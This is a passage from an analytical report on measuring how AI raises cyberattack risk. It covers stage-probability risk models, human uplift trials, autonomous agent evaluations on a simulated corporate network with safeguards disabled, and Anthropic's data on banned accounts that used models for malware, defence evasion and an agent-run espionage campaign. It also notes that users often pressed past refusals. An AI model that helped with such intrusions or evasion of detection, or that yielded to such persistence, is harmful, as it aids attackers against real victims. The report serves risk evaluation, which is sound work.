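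The attack's probability of success is the product of the success probabilities of the remaining tactics, each estimated assuming that all earlier tactics succeeded. For a tactic that an attacker uses several times, such as lateral movement, the experts give one probability that covers every use.

These are the most likely values for the ransomware model without AI. The last column recalculates the product with one tactic made certain.

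| Tactic | Chance of success | Chance for the whole attack if this tactic always succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 100% | 6.4% |
| Resource development | 100% | 6.4% |
| Initial access | 60% | 10.7% |
| Execution | 50% | 12.8% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 9.1% |
| Discovery | 85% | 7.5% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 9.8% |
| Collection | 90% | 7.1% |
| Command and control | 90% | 7.1% |
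| Exfiltration | 85% | 7.5% |
| Impact | 80% | 8.0% |

Execution limits the attack's chance of success more than any other tactic, but even perfect help with it would only double that chance. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues that likelihood can be used to identify bottlenecks, as cost is, and may suit more kinds of risk. The two measures can identify very different stages as bottlenecks. Weaponization and reconnaissance took 55 per cent of the average attack's cost in Google DeepMind's survey. In this model, the nearest tactics, resource development and reconnaissance, are already certain to succeed, so improving them cannot raise the attack's chance of success.

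### From benchmark scores to estimates

To measure how capable an AI system is, Murray and colleagues considered about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and chose Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws. They ranked the tasks in each by difficulty and selected five. For every factor in a model, they asked experts what its value would be if attackers had an AI system that could do all the tasks up to a given level. The ransomware model has ten such factors, so each expert made 50 estimates, each with a lowest and a highest plausible value. The experts discussed their answers and then made all the estimates again.

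The benchmarks often match the factors only loosely. For instance, neither tests social engineering, and Murray and colleagues had to use Cybench's cryptography tasks as an indicator of how well AI would help with ransom negotiations.

To save effort, the study left out questions about tactics that already succeed at least 85 per cent of the time. Each of these tactics has little room to improve, but the ransomware model contains four with success rates below 100 per cent. If AI made all four certain to succeed, the whole attack would succeed 1.7 times as often.

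A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the estimates. For each run, it selects one expert at random and draws all the values from that expert's ranges. The simulation produces a range of possible annual damage.

### Why the shares reduce to logarithms

Attribution is simple in a model like this because a logarithm turns a product into a sum. Murray and colleagues define the value of a set of factors as the logarithm of the risk when the factors in the set have their values with AI and all the others keep their baseline values. Adding factor *i* to a set replaces its baseline value *B*ᵢ with the AI-assisted value *U*ᵢ, so the logarithm of the risk changes by

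log *U*ᵢ − log *B*ᵢ = log(*U*ᵢ / *B*ᵢ).

This change does not depend on which factors are already in the set, so factor *i* contributes the same amount in every order. Its Shapley value, the average of its contributions over all orders, is therefore log(*U*ᵢ / *B*ᵢ), which can be calculated without listing or sampling the orders. Murray and colleagues convert the contributions to percentages by dividing each one by the sum of their absolute values.

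Suppose an exhibition needs both a loan and a sponsor. New software raises the chance of getting the loan from 0.2 to 0.4 and the chance of finding a sponsor from 0.5 to 0.6, so the overall chance rises from 0.10 to 0.24. The loan's chance doubled, while the sponsor's rose by a factor of 1.2. If credit for the increase is divided in proportion to the natural logarithms of these factors (0.693 and 0.182), the loan gets about 79 per cent and the sponsor about 21 per cent.

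In percentage points, the better chance of a loan alone adds 10, the better chance of a sponsor alone adds 2, and both together add 14, so 2 of the 14 points depend on both improvements. Taking logarithms removes this joint effect, because the separate factors, 2 and 1.2, multiply to exactly the combined factor of 2.4.

If an attack's overall chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each stage, an evaluator can test one stage at a time and multiply the gains to predict the overall gain. Time savings can't be combined this way when stages run in parallel, because the time saved by speeding up one stage depends on how long the stages alongside it take.

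The logarithmic shares do not show how much the risk grew, since the absolute shares add up to 100 per cent whether it rose by a tenth or tenfold. They are also undefined when the baseline is zero, because no finite ratio describes a rise from zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem for attacks that nobody currently attempts, which are the ones AI might make possible.

The total that the attribution divides also differs slightly from the simulated risk. The attribution multiplies the average value of each factor, whereas the simulation averages the products. If one expert puts two factors at 1 each and another puts them at 3 each, the attribution gives 4 and the simulation gives 5.

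### What the models found

With late-2025 AI, estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and rose most for phishing by amateurs. It fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues' estimates were generally higher still for a hypothetical AI system that could do every task in both benchmarks. AI is already close to that on one of them, Cybench, where *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts the best result at about 93 per cent.

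None of the four main factors explained most of the change across all the scenarios, though the number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. AI therefore seems to increase both the number and the quality of attacks, in proportions that depend on the kind of attack.

Murray and colleagues then divided the change in the probability of success among the tactics. In their summary, they name execution, impact and initial access as the three with the most uplift. In their results section, they name five, adding lateral movement and privilege escalation. Neither list holds for every scenario, since initial access is among the most important tactics in many scenarios but has a negative share of the change in others.

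They also looked for signs that AI lets the same kind of group attack bigger victims. For ransomware, the estimated number of groups attacking small companies rose, while the number attacking large ones hardly changed.

### How reliable the estimates are

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine took part. For the other eight, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, generated the estimates in the roles of five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

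Murray and colleagues also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario, where they could be compared with the human experts. On average, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of actors, were up to 70 per cent lower. These gaps grow when the estimates are multiplied. If two factors are each 70 per cent lower, their product is about one-eleventh as large. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in places.

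Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth. But if the simulated experts are as cautious about quantities in the other eight scenarios, the shares of uplift attributed there to actors, attempts and damage are smaller than human experts would have estimated, and the share attributed to the probability of success is larger.

Negative shares need careful interpretation. The simulated experts sometimes argued that AI tools would hinder an attacker, which would be a real negative effect. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, and this alone can lower an average. For quantities, Murray and colleagues use a probability curve whose average is calculated as in PERT. If the baseline number of actors is most likely 10, with limits of 1 and 40, the average is 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps 10 as the most likely value but sets the limits at 5 and 15,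 the average falls to 10. The attribution then shows AI reducing the number of actors by about a quarter, although the expert predicted no change in the most likely number.

Other answers were inconsistent. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less uplift from a more capable AI system, even though it could do everything the weaker one could. One human expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline.

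Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The models also assume that defenders do not respond, so they leave out any benefit that AI brings to defence.

Experts can also estimate the outcome directly, which avoids multiplying many uncertain numbers. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* surveyed experts on the total annual damage from worm attacks. Their median estimate was two to five times higher when they assumed the relevant AI capability was widely available. Such a total doesn't show which stage caused the increase, so attribution still requires stage estimates.

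### Time inside the number of attempts

Murray and colleagues set the success rate for reconnaissance and resource development to 100 per cent because they count an attempt only once the attacker has found a target and has the necessary tools. The model treats a group that often fails to get that far as one that makes fewer attempts. If AI improves the quality of preparation, the experts are supposed to raise the chances of success at later tactics. The model therefore attributes the uplift from better preparation to initial access, execution or the number of attempts, and never to the preparatory tactics themselves.

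The number of attempts comes partly from an estimate of labour. Murray and colleagues assume that half of all attempts fail after one day of work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days and may succeed. The average is

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.25 person-days,

which they round up to five. Six of a group's ten members work on attacks, so they could make six attempts in a five-day week. Murray and colleagues halve this to three because people have to coordinate and wait for one another. That gives about 150 attempts a year. Two other calculations, based on past attacks and on how often a group needs a payout to stay motivated, gave 350 and 400. They settled on 200.

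Person-days measure effort. If AI cut the longest attempts from ten days of work to five, the average would fall to three days and the same people could make about 40 per cent more attempts. If a group worked in parallel and did the same ten days of work in half the calendar time, the average would not change. The only allowance for waiting is the rough halving from six attempts a week to three, which does not show which stage causes the wait.

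Murray and colleagues cite a security company's finding that the average time ransomware attackers spent inside a network fell from 4.5 days in 2022 to less than 24 hours in 2023, probably because they wanted to avoid detection. The calculation of attempts does not use this figure. But if faster attacks are harder to detect, speed also raises the chance of success at several tactics. The attribution would then credit those tactics without showing that speed was the cause.

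### Why 0.084 and 0.60 disagree

Anterola and colleagues, who propose common danger thresholds for AI companies, estimated the chance that an attacker could take control of a company's network in two ways and got very different results. Multiplying stage probabilities borrowed from SaferAI's ransomware model gave 0.084. An end-to-end evaluation suggests 0.60, because Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released in April 2026, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. They describe the two numbers as estimates of the same quantity and leave the sevenfold difference as an open question.

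The two numbers are less comparable than that description implies. The 0.084 comes from SaferAI's values without AI, while the 0.60 is an AI system's success rate. Anterola and colleagues also left out two of SaferAI's tactics, discovery and command-and-control. Including them would lower the product to 0.064 and widen the gap.

The settings also differ. Every attempt in the simulated network uses the same fixed route in, while SaferAI's figures allow for security software and staff who might notice an intruder. The table below shows how much these differences could matter. It starts with the product used by Anterola and colleagues, then substitutes SaferAI's most likely values for an AI system that can do every benchmark task, and finally treats the two early tactics as certain to succeed.

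| Assumptions | Product |
|---|---|
| Values without AI | 0.084 |
| Values with AI | 0.19 |
| Values with AI, initial access certain | 0.24 |
| Values with AI, initial access and execution certain | 0.40 |

The last figure is consistent with the test result. Six successes in ten attempts give a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.88, and an earlier evaluation of the same model recorded only three in ten. The calculation generously assumes certain success at two tactics, so it shows only that differences in setting could explain much of the gap.

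Retries could have an even larger effect. If every tactic in the original product had a second, independent try, the product would rise from 0.084 to 0.47. An AI agent in a simulated network can repeat a failed step until its computing budget runs out, and Anterola and colleagues note that success rises with that budget. In a real network, a failed step may alert the defenders and end the attempt. But SaferAI's figures may already include some retries. When Murray and colleagues set the value for execution, they took into account that an attacker whose first method fails could try another.

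Correlation between stages is another possible cause of the gap. Suppose half of all teams are skilled enough to pass both of two stages, and the other half fail both. Each stage has a success rate of 50 per cent, so multiplying the two rates gives 25 per cent, although half of the teams succeed. To get the correct product, the second rate must cover only teams that passed the first stage, and their rate is 100 per cent. SaferAI asks experts for such conditional probabilities, so correlation can explain the gap only if the experts did not fully adjust for it, which is plausible given how many stages they have to judge.

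The kind of attack seems to matter less. AI agents in the simulated network struggled most with lateral movement and exfiltration, whereas uplift in SaferAI's models was highest for other tactics. Anterola and colleagues tried a range of values for lateral movement and exfiltration, but the product only varied from about 0.05 to 0.12.

Their estimates of total harm use the 0.60, not the product. For the same kind of attack without AI, they assume a success rate of 0.50, which they chose so that all their attack types together would add up to $500 billion of cybercrime a year. AI makes success 1.2 times as likely relative to a baseline of 0.50, and seven times as likely relative to 0.084. With the lower baseline, success probability would contribute about eleven times as much in a logarithmic attribution. Having people attempt the same simulated attack without AI would replace both assumptions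 with a measured baseline.

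## What trials with human participants measured at each stage

In a trial with human participants, one group attempts a task with AI and another without, so researchers can measure the baseline instead of assuming it. Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND ran such a trial of cyberattack skills, commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute.

### RAND's three attack chains

Aguirre and colleagues gave half of their 157 participants access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some participants were novices, and others had technical backgrounds, some in cybersecurity. They attempted three attack chains, each a series of questions. The chains covered network operations, operating system exploitation, and the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities.

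The gains on the easiest chain, 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants, are uncertain. RAND's estimates for completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant, and a trial this size could easily miss a real effect. Even if all 157 participants had been novices and about half had succeeded, chance could easily have produced a gap of up to 16 points.

The apparent advantage of novices over technical participants is even less certain. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* says that testing whether an effect differs between two kinds of people takes about four times as many participants as testing the effect itself.

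Safeguards also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer them, and 40 per cent of those had to follow up three or more times. People using a model without safeguards might therefore have gained more than the measured uplift.

### Early gains and later gains

The novices' gains were largest on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and distinguish it from "execution" uplift, which would help with every task in the chain.

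Both kinds can lead to the same number of completed chains. Suppose 1,000 trainees take a course with three exams and must pass each exam to sit the next. Without help, half of those who sit each exam pass it.

| Help given | Pass exam 1 | Pass exam 2 | Pass exam 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 250 | 125 |
| With exam 1 only | 800 | 400 | 200 |
| With all three exams equally | 585 | 342 | 200 |

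In the middle row, the pass rate for the second and third exams is still 50 per cent. An examiner who looked only at those rates would conclude that the help was useless, even though 60 per cent more people finished the course. Similarly, an evaluation that tested only the late stages of an attack could miss a large rise in the number of people who reach them.

Aguirre and colleagues think the early gains came from some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue. If AI mostly keeps people from giving up, it adds attackers and attempts without making any stage easier. The team advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

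In a more recent trial, the clearest gain came at a later stage. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 matched pairs of people who each spent eight hours on a penetration test, an authorised attack to find weaknesses in a network. One member of each pair could use the agent Claude Code, running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the other had no AI.

All 40 participants got into the outer part of the test network. Thirteen of the 20 with AI then reached the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without it. If the pairing is ignored, a gap that large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. The AI group also found more weaknesses on average (15.3 compared with 5.6), though someone without AI had the highest individual score.

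These results are compatible with RAND's if AI helps most where people would otherwise get stuck and the model can get them through. Many of RAND's novices struggled from the start, but nobody in the later trial failed the first stage, so AI could not improve the success rate there. RAND's participants used 2025 models as chatbots, while the later group had an agent that could run commands itself. The amount of uplift therefore depends on the participants, the AI system and the task as well as the stage.

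The participants still had to direct the agent, most often late in the attack. Yu and colleagues counted 1,131 interventions, 31 per cent of which came while participants were trying to extend an attack beyond the access they already had. The same AI system working alone found 22 weaknesses but never reached the internal network.

Other researchers have measured progress within tasks. Che, Poveda and colleagues, in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, studied low-skilled attackers who usually rely on other people's code. They split eight tasks, drawn from five ATT&CK tactics, into steps and recorded how far 38 novices got in 101 attempts. Participants with AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71).

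A second analysis estimated the effect on each of the eight tasks and combined the results. It found that a participant with AI-written code had a 59 per cent chance of doing better than one without it, with an interval of 46 to 72 per cent, which includes even odds. Steps also vary in length and difficulty, so 0.88 of a step could mean a few minutes or most of a task.

Che and colleagues found that weaker performers gained most, closing 47 per cent of the gap to the top performers on average. This fits RAND's larger estimate for novices. Some of the gain may be regression to the mean, because people selected for a poor result tend to do better on another attempt even without help.

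### Why the speed of those who finish can mislead

RAND's speedups, 2.2 times for novices and 1.4 times for technical participants, cover only people who completed a challenge. So few completed the harder challenges that the figures must come almost entirely from the easiest chain. They also do not show at which stage people saved time.

A time limit can hide a speed-up completely. Suppose the time people need to solve a puzzle is spread evenly between 0 and 20 hours, a tool halves everyone's time, and the session ends after eight hours.

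| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average time if there were no limit | 10 hours | 5 hours |
| Share who finish within eight hours | 40% | 80% |
| Average time of those who finish | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Average time if everyone else counts as eight hours | 6.4 hours | 4.8 hours |

The tool doubled everyone's speed, but the people who finished took four hours on average in both groups, so the whole benefit appears as a higher completion rate. The restricted mean in the last row includes everyone, but its speed-up of 1.33 is still below the true value of 2 because the session ended before the slowest people could finish.

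The comparison could also overstate how much AI sped people up, if refusals led some AI users who would have finished slowly to give up. RAND's 2.2 could therefore be too low or too high, even before allowing for chance.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by Meta, recorded whether 62 volunteers completed each phase of an attack and how long they took. The volunteers worked for one hour with a search engine and then for one hour with Meta's Llama 3 405B model. The study found no significant uplift in completion rates. Because everyone used AI after an hour of practice, comparing the two hours cannot fully separate the effect of AI from the effect of practice.

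Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, ran a three-day competition with 36 separate challenges, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the elite AI teams were 312 per cent faster, while weaker AI teams were 12.5 per cent slower than comparable teams without AI. But *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the team that completed all 36 challenges was human, and that the best AI team completed 32.

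These data come from a vendor, and the teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so strong teams may be more likely to adopt it. Pogorelec reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in the company's 2026 competition used AI agents. The median solution in that event came 13.8 hours after the start, compared with 26 hours two years earlier, but the challenges and competitors had also changed.

Even a reliable measurement of the time saved on a challenge would not show how much time would be saved on a real operation. For example, if the kind of work RAND tested took up half of an operation's time and waiting took up the rest, doing that work 2.2 times as fast would make the whole operation only about 1.4 times as fast, by Amdahl's law.

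### Stages that only some participants reach

Random assignment makes the two groups similar at the start of a trial, but the participants who reach the second stage may differ between groups. Suppose 40 of 100 students are well prepared for a course with two exams. Without a tutor, only those 40 pass the first exam, and 80 per cent of them pass the second. With a tutor, 30 of the other 60 also pass the first exam. The tutor also raises the chance of passing the second exam from 80 to 90 per cent for the well-prepared students and from 20 to 30 per cent for the others.

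Now 45 of the 70 students who reach the second exam pass it. The pass rate has fallen from 80 to 64 per cent, even though the tutor helped every student. For the same reason, a trial that compares success at a late stage only among participants who reached it can make AI appear to lower their success.

Yu and colleagues compared participants who reached the internal network. Those with AI found weaknesses on 7.8 systems on average, and those without it on 8.0. These averages don't show that AI stopped helping at that point, because only three people got in without it. Those three were probably among the most skilled, which may have raised their average.

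*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten people attempted a three-day task. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI completed it, compared with one of the five without. Only one person in the group without AI reached the third day, so we can learn almost nothing from that group's 100 per cent success rate for the day. Experts helped people who got stuck, so the results do not show what novices could do alone.

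Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a task into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the one before, so that every participant contributes to the result for every stage. But because everyone starts each segment from the same prepared position, the trial no longer captures mistakes that people carry forward or time they spend waiting for an earlier stage. To measure how long the whole task takes, a trial would also need complete attempts.

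### Gains on separate tasks without a gain on the whole

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), tested novices on eight sets of separate computer-based tasks rather than a whole workflow. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

A trial that tested a whole workflow found a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt a set of laboratory tasks. The core sequence of three tasks was completed by 5.2 per cent of the AI group and 6.6 per cent of the group with only the internet. But at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, a larger share of the AI group succeeded. The two trials differed in scope, but the second also required physical work, so comparing them does not show how much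 of a gain on separate tasks usually disappears in a whole workflow.

In the second trial, which also measured time, the AI group completed one task about six days sooner on average, but the time to complete the core sequence did not differ significantly between groups. This pattern would be expected under the critical path method if another task was holding up the sequence. But only nine people completed the sequence, so the trial could not have detected even a fairly large time saving. The effect on the completion rate is just as uncertain, since the confidence interval runs from a quarter of the rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate.

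Hong and colleagues compared times using the restricted mean for everyone assigned to a group, including 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions. This was more careful than comparing only the participants who finished. They also warned that participants worked on several tasks in parallel, so the time to complete one task is only a rough guide to how quickly people worked on it. Someone could finish one task sooner by postponing another.

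How researchers record success at each stage can change which stage looks like the bottleneck. In the same trial, the original coding showed 56 people in the AI group succeeding at an early planning step, of whom 12 succeeded at the practical work that followed. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and Sanders (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had started the practical work with a plan that could have succeeded. If only those 29 are counted, the success rate for the practical work rises from 21 per cent to as much as 41 per cent. Much of the apparent bottleneck in practical skill was a planning failure, and AI had often given the wrong advice.

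### What a trial would have to record

Researchers would need to record more than completion rates and successful participants' times to show that AI shortened a whole operation. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers most of what they would need, although its 33 guidelines concern AI trials in general.

| What to record | Reason | Closest guideline |
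|---|---|---|
| Time from the start to the final goal, chosen beforehand as the main result | Researchers could otherwise pick whichever stage happened to speed up | Fix one primary outcome before the trial |
| The result for everyone assigned to each group | Those who finish are a selected group | Analyse people by assigned group, whether or not they used AI |
| Who dropped out, and when | AI may change who gives up | Track dropouts by group and publish a participant flow diagram |
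| AI use in both groups | The control group may not be free of AI | Monitor which tools people use |
| When each stage started and finished, including repeats | Shows where people saved time and which stages overlapped | Log start and completion times for tasks |
| Working time and waiting time | Separates effort from elapsed time | Log active and idle time |
| Which stages had to wait for others | Shows whether a faster stage only gained slack | None |

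The guidelines also warn that speed can be a poor measure of skill, because AI can make people faster without making them more capable. That objection does not apply when the question is how long an operation takes. The guidelines recommend a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, and the six-day saving found by Hong and colleagues (p = 0.02) does not meet that threshold.

None of the 33 guidelines mentions time-to-event analysis, the standard way to handle participants who have not finished when a trial ends. Hong and colleagues used this method, which treats those participants as unfinished at that point, without guessing when they would have finished, and estimates the share of each group that has finished by each moment.

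The method can be informative even when many people do not finish. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, 65 per cent of the AI group reached the internal network within eight hours, compared with 15 per cent of the other group. The median time to reach it was therefore under eight hours for the AI group and over eight hours for the other group. AI seems to have shortened the time to this intermediate goal, but the trial does not show by how much. Almost nobody in either group finished RAND's harder chains, so no analysis of finishing times could show whether AI would have saved time in a longer session.

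Even a longer session would overstate how much AI could shorten an attack if the test left out the waits in a real operation. When participants can begin each stage as soon as they are ready, almost all the elapsed time is work that AI might speed up. In a real operation, some of the time may be spent waiting for someone at the target to act.

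## What autonomous agents and recorded misuse show about the remaining bottlenecks

The Claude Code agent that solved every challenge from RAND's human trial had almost no expert help. Sperisen and colleagues ran it on Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models and gave it simple instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge. A person stepped in only to handle unresponsive processes.

The agent needed less than an hour for each challenge, whereas Aguirre and colleagues had given people eight hours. Anyone who spent all eight hours on one challenge without solving it took at least eight times as long as the agent. The ratio could be much higher, because nobody knows when these people would have finished, if ever. The agent's advantage over a specialist could be smaller.

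The agent used newer models than the participants' chatbots did, and it could run commands itself. The comparison does not show how much each advantage contributed.

Some of the time saved may be time that novices would have spent waiting for someone else to release exploit code. Sperisen and colleagues point out that unskilled attackers used to depend on code written by better programmers, even to exploit a known weakness. An agent can write that code on demand.

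In one case, a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same target. If the reported times include any such runs, they understate how long a fresh target would take. Sperisen and colleagues also warn that a real system may be quicker and cheaper to attack again if its owner has not fully cleaned up after an earlier incident.

None of the targets had active defenders who could detect an attack and respond to it. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future tests will probably need them. They add that AI may also be helping defenders, which a test of attackers alone leaves out.

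### Zero Energy

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a harder test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no deliberately planted route for attackers to find. It followed many recommended security practices, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed its design. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the network without human help. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

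| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra has only 11 completed runs because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve runs would be unlikely if its true success rate were below about 74 per cent, but they do not prove that it always succeeds.

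The models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. The International AI Safety Report 2026 had found that AI could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks, but that finding no longer holds for simulated networks. In TechInformed's description of the finding, agents lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors.

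The conditions were easier than in a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public versions would do. *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题* (陈, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, adds that the network was smaller than a typical company's and that no security staff were responding to the attack. A configuration error also gave the models more access to the internal network than AISI intended, although they still had no login credentials. AISI therefore says the test cannot show whether the models could avoid detection, stay in a real network for long or do damage there.

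The missing safeguards may soon matter less. According to 陈's article, AISI estimates that models anyone can download are usually four to six months behind the best ones, and users can remove the safeguards from such models. AISI also thinks the tested models can probably do more than the test showed.

### Interpreting the total running time

The fastest of twelve runs succeeded in 5 hours and 18 minutes, so no stage in that run can have taken longer than that. This upper limit is useful if a stage used to take specialists weeks, but the median run took nearly three times as long.

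The medians also avoid a problem in the human trials, where the average time covered only the people who finished. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, so the medians don't depend on guesses about how long failures would have taken.

The size of the uplift depends on the baseline. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra saved 27 hours at the median but was no more likely to succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra also raised the success rate from zero to 100 per cent compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, but the speed-up can't be calculated because the older model never finished. The published results do not compare the models with people attempting the same network.

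The nearest comparison with people comes from Hack The Box's competition, where the tasks were separate and teams chose whether to use AI. Pogorelec reports that teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of teams without it, but among the top 5 per cent the ratio was only 1.69. The measured uplift for Zero Energy might therefore be much smaller against an expert baseline than against a novice one.

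Without separate times for each stage, nobody can tell where the 27 hours came from. GPT-6.2 Astra may have been faster at every stage, or it may have almost eliminated one long stage. It may also have followed fewer dead ends, which would save time even if it did no step more quickly.

Both models cost between $10 and $11 per hour at the median, so time and cost fell by similar proportions. This is expected when an agent works continuously without waiting. In an operation with long waits, time and cost could fall by different proportions, because an agent uses little computing while it waits for a reply.

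A running time also covers only the stages inside the test. If museum staff waited 60 days for display cases and then installed an exhibition in five hours, the installation time would not include the wait. Similarly, Zero Energy did not time the choice of a target, any work to get the access the models started with, or what an attacker would do after taking over the network.

Other evidence about gaining access is limited. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. These cases show that agents can get into some real systems, but not how quickly they could get into a chosen target.

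### Detection could make an attack slower

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* explains that AISI's earlier networks did not penalize models for actions that would have triggered an alert. Zero Energy had stronger security controls but still no staff responding. If people were watching, an agent might have to give up its quickest methods or pause between steps, so detection could lengthen an attack as well as stop it.

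The few published scores suggest that models are improving more slowly at evasion. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on separate tasks.

| Type of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra also failed against fully hardened targets. Evasion therefore looks like a bottleneck in the chance of success, but these success rates do not measure how long evasion takes. GPT-6.2 Astra may do better, since Irregular tested an earlier model.

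### Where banned users asked for help

Records of misuse supplement tests of AI's capabilities by showing what attackers ask it to do. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observed actions to the fourteen-tactic version of ATT&CK. Together, the accounts covered all fourteen tactics, and the median account used 16 techniques.

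| Activity | Share of accounts that used AI for it |
|---|---|
| Defence evasion | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Most of these users wanted help with preparing and disguising software. Lateral movement, privilege escalation, exfiltration and impact together made up only 8.7 per cent of observed actions. But their use of AI shifted slightly towards work inside networks between the first and second halves of the year. Account discovery rose by 8.9 per cent and automated exfiltration by 6.2 per cent, while capability development fell by 12 per cent and phishing by 8.6 per cent.

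Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of three parts: how threatening the user appears, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. They added the parts because multiplying them would give a score of zero whenever one was missing, such as when someone built working malware but had no known victim. The scores therefore indicate which cases deserve attention and do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

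The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Some of that difference may arise because the scoring gives extra weight to such activities.

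### Frequent use and time saved

The number of accounts that use AI for a task does not measure how much sooner they finish. Suppose 100 museums get new software. Ninety use it to write labels nine days faster, but they open no earlier because the labels weren't delaying them. Five use it to speed up the customs forms for their display cases, and only those five open earlier, by two days.

Only 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5 per cent) used AI for lateral movement, and there are several possible explanations. AI may have been of little use there, or the model may have refused to help. Anthropic may have banned some users before they got that far. Many attackers also never get into a network, and so have no use for such help. If only 10 per cent of the 832 users ever got in, the 54 accounts would be about 65 per cent of those who could have used AI for lateral movement.

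Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and their data cover only Anthropic's models. Attackers who escaped detection or used other models may have used AI differently.

Evasion was the most common category among the banned accounts, yet GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at it than its predecessor in Irregular's tests. The two sources do not measure quite the same thing, because disguising a file beforehand is different from avoiding notice in a live network. Still, the accounts show only that attackers want help with evasion.

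### Delays between stages and human decisions

The most dangerous user in Anthropic's data was the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored actor. The group received the maximum risk score of 100, but it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users and fewer than several low-risk ones. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to how the group connected the stages, with an agent carrying out one after another and deciding what to do next. ATT&CK has no category for an agent connecting stages in this way.

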